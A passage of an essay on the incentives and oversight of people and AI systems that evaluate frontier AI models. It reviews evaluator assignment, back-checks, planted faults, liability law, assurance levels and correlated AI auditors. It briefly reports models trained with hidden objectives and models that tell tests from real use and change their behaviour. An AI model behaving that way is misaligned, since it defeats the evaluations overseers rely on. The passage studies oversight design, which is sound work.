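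They also reanalysed an earlier, more optimistic experiment, in which people working with a model answered hard questions better than either could alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This undermines the idea that participants succeeded by cross-examining the model. Participants may instead have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest.

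For example, if a person knows 20% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the rest, together they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%. The person improves on the model's score without catching any errors by questioning it. This improvement will shrink as models learn what only people knew.

An evaluator may pass a model that should have failed because she trusts it too much or because she wants to please its developer. Back-checks with penalties can deter an evaluator who wants to please the developer. But one who trusts the model too much already believes she is telling the truth, so she needs better evidence or a procedure that makes her consider the opposite view.

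## Oversight that does not assume an honest evaluator

The Gujarat reform worked without anyone having to identify the honest auditors. It reduced what auditors could gain by lying and made lies more likely to be discovered. Proposals for overseeing AI borrow parts of that reform, along with many rules from financial auditing. Good evidence supports some of these rules, but others have never been tested.

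### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can reward a lenient one with more work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a fund administrator, independent of developers and evaluators, make the choice instead. The administrator would screen evaluators for competence and security, then pick one by rotation or competitive bidding. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't choose the replacement.

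The best evidence for assigning evaluators at random comes from Gujarat, where a package of changes that included random assignment cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Nobody has tested random assignment on its own. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of organisations may be able to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer would soon know them all, but it still couldn't avoid the strictest one, because it wouldn't choose its evaluator.

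Access is a bigger problem. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who can examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An assigned evaluator therefore needs an enforceable right to see the system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling access rights in the contract, so that a developer can't restrict them once a review has started. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

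Pooled funding addresses the evaluator's dependence on a client's fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which their industry body would help start. Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy, like the one that supports the PCAOB, because a voluntary fund depends on the companies' goodwill. An industry-run fund has another weakness. Developers as a group may prefer lenient evaluators, even if no developer can choose its own.

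The cost seems manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit of one AI system costs $300,000 to $600,000. If five developers each released a model every two months, auditing all 30 releases in a year would cost $9 million to $18 million, and repeating a fifth of the audits would add about $2 million to $4 million.

Pooled funding would do little for an evaluator like METR, which takes no money from AI companies but still worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in. METR could lose access, so a legal right to it would probably protect its honesty more than a different source of income.

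Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures. This removes a reason to exaggerate or conceal failures. Where someone can repeat the measurement, paying for accuracy, as in Gujarat, is probably better because it rewards evaluators whose results match the repeat measurement.

### Back-checks and planted faults

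Back-checks are meant to catch the lies that better incentives fail to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of the fund for repeat tests and other follow-up work, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto. Gujarat's regulator left out back-checks when it adopted the reform.

Repeat tests of AI models are harder to interpret than repeat measurements of smoke. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs because of the model's version, its settings or chance. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model broke into a network on two of 20 attempts, and a back-checker counts six of 20. Even if both were honest, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly a quarter of the time. If the counts were 20 and 60 out of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Back-checkers therefore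 need many attempts and an unchanged copy of the model.

AI evaluation has one advantage here, because a computer can record every attempt. Suppose two of 20 attempted break-ins succeed and the evaluator leaves both out of her report. A back-checker who reads ten of the 20 records at random has a 76% chance of finding at least one of the successes, without rerunning any tests. This works only if the evaluator can't alter the records, and it doesn't reveal tests she chose not to run.

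An oversight body could plant faults and measure how often evaluators report them. Forensic laboratories already test their examiners with simulated cases. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing such cases into AI evaluators' routine work, so that evaluators don't know which ones are tests. For instance, the oversight body could have a dangerous behaviour trained into a copy of a model and check whether the evaluator reports it.

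In a similar exercise in 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The teams knew there was something to find and had good reason to report it, so the exercise tested their skill rather than their honesty.

Measuring a reporting rate also takes many planted faults. If an evaluator reports 12 out of 20, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Few evaluators do enough work for anyone to plant 20 faults in it, so an oversight body could more easily estimate a rate for the whole profession than for one person. It would also have to check the test records to see whether the evaluator had triggered each unreported fault. Otherwise it couldn't distinguish faults she overlooked from faults she found but didn't report.

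The developer would probably have to help plant the fault, and could then warn the evaluator, which would defeat the test. No one appears to have used this method to measure the honesty of AI evaluators.

### Signatures and whistleblowers

An auditor who signs a report is personally responsible if it is false. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors might sign their findings, partly because an audit team could otherwise use an independent lead auditor as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that signing makes people more honest, although it seems to work mainly on people who already have a conscience, and the evidence from real audits is mixed.

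Signing reports could also make honesty riskier for evaluators, because AI evaluation is a small field. The developer that receives an unwelcome report may be the signatory's next employer, and it would know whom to blame. As a compromise, evaluators could sign the version that goes to a regulator and publish the public version under their organisation's name.

Whistleblowers matter when a whole organisation keeps quiet, as the audit-firm cases illustrate. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels for developers' employees and, in the most demanding audits, bounties for people who reveal computing power a developer has hidden.

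Some evidence suggests that rewards lead more employees to report fraud. In a 2010 study of fraud at large American companies, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health-care companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees can often claim a reward under the False Claims Act. Those employees may also see more of the fraud, so the reward may explain only part of the gap.

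California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, protects developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report a grave danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In-house red-teamers should benefit, but the law offers no reward for reporting and doesn't protect the staff of outside evaluators. European whistleblower rules do cover contractors and their staff, and the EU's AI Act applies those rules to breaches of the Act.

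The False Claims Act would be difficult to copy for AI safety because it pays whistleblowers out of money that the government recovers. A false safety report may cost the government nothing, so the reward would have to come from another source, such as a share of any fine.

### Liability for false statements

SB 53 also bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about those models' catastrophic risks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which roughly separates misreporting from honest error. A large developer that breaks this rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

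The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluating their most advanced models and, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate them too. The code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Under the Act itself, a developer that gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

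The difference in scale matters for deterrence. Suppose a developer gains $50 million by hiding a fault that would have delayed a launch. A single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. If its turnover is $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, and a chance of just over 8% of paying that would be enough to deter it. Real fines may be far below the maximum, though, and a scandal would cost the developer money beyond the fine.

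Proving that a developer made a false statement would also be hard. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and adapt their behaviour, which could undermine the assessments that both SB 53 and the European rules rely on. A developer that hid a bad result could use this as an excuse and say the model had behaved well in testing.

These duties fall on developers, so an outside evaluator who knowingly softens a finding breaks neither SB 53's rule on false statements nor the European code. She might still be liable under her contract or general fraud law.

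Newer American laws deal with evaluators directly. Kalkar and colleagues list a July 2026 Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers. California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets evaluators apply for a state designation but doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

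A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would protect honest mistakes and reduce the legal risk of an honest report, while liars could still be sued. But it might also protect an evaluator who suspects a fault and avoids looking for it, since the evaluator could claim to have been careless and that would be hard to disprove.

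### Assurance levels and conflict rules

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. Higher levels require more access, more time and less reliance on what the developer says.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
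| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they didn't sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible.

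The scheme focuses more on dishonest developers than on dishonest auditors, especially at the lower levels. At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team does the work under lighter independence rules, so one person might be able to suppress a finding. At AAL-3, there are several auditors, an oversight body can inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the developer has to pay for it. Even there, Brundage and colleagues assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent, which is much safer than assuming that all of them are. A second auditor and independent funding don't need new technology, so regulators could require both at lower levels too.

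The proposed conflict-of-interest rules are as follows:

- Lead auditors may not own shares directly in the company they audit, and other team members must disclose theirs.
- People who move between developers and auditors must wait for a cooling-off period, with some flexibility while experts are scarce.
- Audit firms must keep auditing strictly separate from other services, such as consulting.
- Audit firms should not depend on one client for a material share of their income.

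Other industries often set the limit for that last rule at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher because there are few frontier developers.

Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard setting minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Brundage and colleagues, payment under AEF-1 must not depend on results, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and they should be free to choose their methods. Kalkar and colleagues add that people who own shares in a company, or whose immediate family do, should take no part in evaluating it. This is stricter than the AAL scheme,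 which lets shareholders work on an audit if they don't lead it. These rules give evaluators fewer reasons to write a false report, but they don't help anyone detect one.

Most of the conflict rules come from financial auditing, and nobody has tested them on AI evaluators. Gujarat's old system required both credentials and rotation, yet its auditors hid most violations, which is a reason not to rely on those two safeguards. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotation to reduce familiarity, which is reasonable, but rotation did not stop Gujarat's auditors from competing to please their clients.

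Disclosing conflicts of interest can make bias worse. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers gave more biased advice when their listeners knew about the conflicts, perhaps because the advisers felt that the listeners had fair warning. Bans on owning shares or selling consulting are easier to defend without testing them first, since they remove an obvious temptation with few drawbacks.

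The evidence is strongest for independent assignment, fixed pay and back-checks used together, but these rules would also take the most control away from developers. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives to developer-paid audits by the end of 2026. In November, Kalkar and colleagues still described a market in which developers choose and pay their evaluators. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which may help explain why the scheme examines developers more closely than auditors.

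### AI auditors

An AI auditor has no career to protect, but people still have to choose it, instruct it and decide what to do with its findings, and those people may be dishonest. It may also have the same blind spots as the system it audits.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because one serious weakness can defeat an audit.

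| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The audited system or its operators | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access |
| Which components does it share with the audited system? | The same model, tools, safeguards and hosting | No AI components, and the data reach it by a separate route |
| Could someone have altered the evidence? | Yes, since it is the system's own account | Only by breaking into specially protected hardware |

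METR's investigation at OpenAI in July would score fairly well on the first question because METR is a separate organisation. But the investigation relied on records that OpenAI controlled, so it scores 1 on evidence, and its AI agents ran on a model that had taken part in the attack. Its overall grade could therefore be no higher than 1, however honest the investigators were.

Shared components matter because auditors that make the same mistakes add little to one another. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics:

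effective number of auditors = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of auditors and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.5, two auditors are equivalent to 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, independent ones. Ten are equivalent to 1.82 and a hundred to 1.98, and no number of auditors is equivalent to more than two. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44.

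The formula describes how much averaging the auditors' verdicts improves accuracy, not how likely at least one auditor is to notice a fault. Suppose each of nine auditors misses 10% of faults and ρ is 0.44. If their mistakes are correlated because a shared flaw sometimes makes all of them miss the same fault, about 4.6% of faults will get past all nine. If they are correlated because some faults are harder to spot than others, only about 0.9% may get past all nine. Adding similar auditors could therefore be nearly useless or quite helpful, and comparing auditors two at a time can't show which.

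Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate, from assumed inputs rather than measurements, that a conventional internal audit would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The calculation assumes that an internal team uses an AI auditor from the same model family as the audited system, that each AI system misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a shared cause. The auditor then catches 9.9% of the faults that the audited system missed. The team is assumed to have a 0.6 chance of reporting each fault the auditor catches, which gives 5.9%. Other plausible inputs give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out any faults that the human team finds for itself.

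The paper assumes that an outside firm paid by the developer would report 90% of what it catches, and that an auditor appointed by a third party would report everything. The 90% looks optimistic, since client-paid auditors in Gujarat disclosed at most 35% of violations. However, the 35% is a share of all violations, including ones the auditors never looked for.

Some of the model's comparisons are less sensitive to these guesses. In it, an outside firm that uses the developer's own AI model reports 9% of faults of the kinds it handles worst, while an internal team with a very different AI auditor and tamper-evident records reports 52%. The internal team's chance of reporting would have to fall from 60% to about 10% to erase that advantage. But the 52% also assumes that a mixture of AI models from different companies makes nearly independent mistakes, and it falls to 31% under a less favourable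 assumption.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person to sign the audit's opinion and to have the authority to withhold it. Even with a perfect AI auditor, the outcome would still depend on that person's honesty.

An AI auditor could send its raw findings to a regulator and the human team at the same time. The regulator might struggle with false alarms, which the model doesn't include, but it wouldn't have to read everything. It could store the findings and compare a random sample with the team's reports, a form of back-check that would take little effort.

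### Scarce experts, secret tests and distrust

Few people are competent to evaluate frontier models, and back-checks need some of them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that the pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, who often share social circles and views about risk. A back-checker might therefore be checking the work of a friend. Some of the work needs less expertise. A competent engineer can compare test records with a report, or repeat an attack from written instructions, even if she couldn't have discovered the attack herself. An oversight body could use such engineers for most checks and reserve the leading experts for a few full repeats chosen at random.

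Secrecy also limits re-testing. Developers restrict access to their models, and evaluators keep their tests secret so that developers can't train on the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends openness about an evaluation's aims and methods, but according to the AI Security Institute, the document also supports withholding details such as data on biological or cyber threats. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly.

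Each back-checker is another person who could leak a test, the way a PCAOB employee leaked inspection plans to KPMG. Secure hardware may eventually let an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues describe trials of this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Until it works for large models, a government institute that already handles secret material could do the back-checks, though somebody would have to check the institute too.

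Heavy monitoring might also weaken people's wish to be honest. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, some Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness roughly doubled. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price and stopped feeling guilty about being late.

In the deterrence condition, this would mean that monitoring lowers c, the personal cost of lying. The auditor in the earlier example had a c of $100,000 and needed no checking. If monitoring reduced her c to zero, she would be honest only if the chance of detection were above 25%. At 10% she would lie, so light monitoring could be worse than none.

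Gujarat's auditors became more honest under monitoring, but most of them had shown few scruples that monitoring could weaken. AI evaluators who took the job because they worry about AI may have more. Random checks of everyone might do less harm because they don't accuse anyone in particular, though no one has tested this on AI evaluators.
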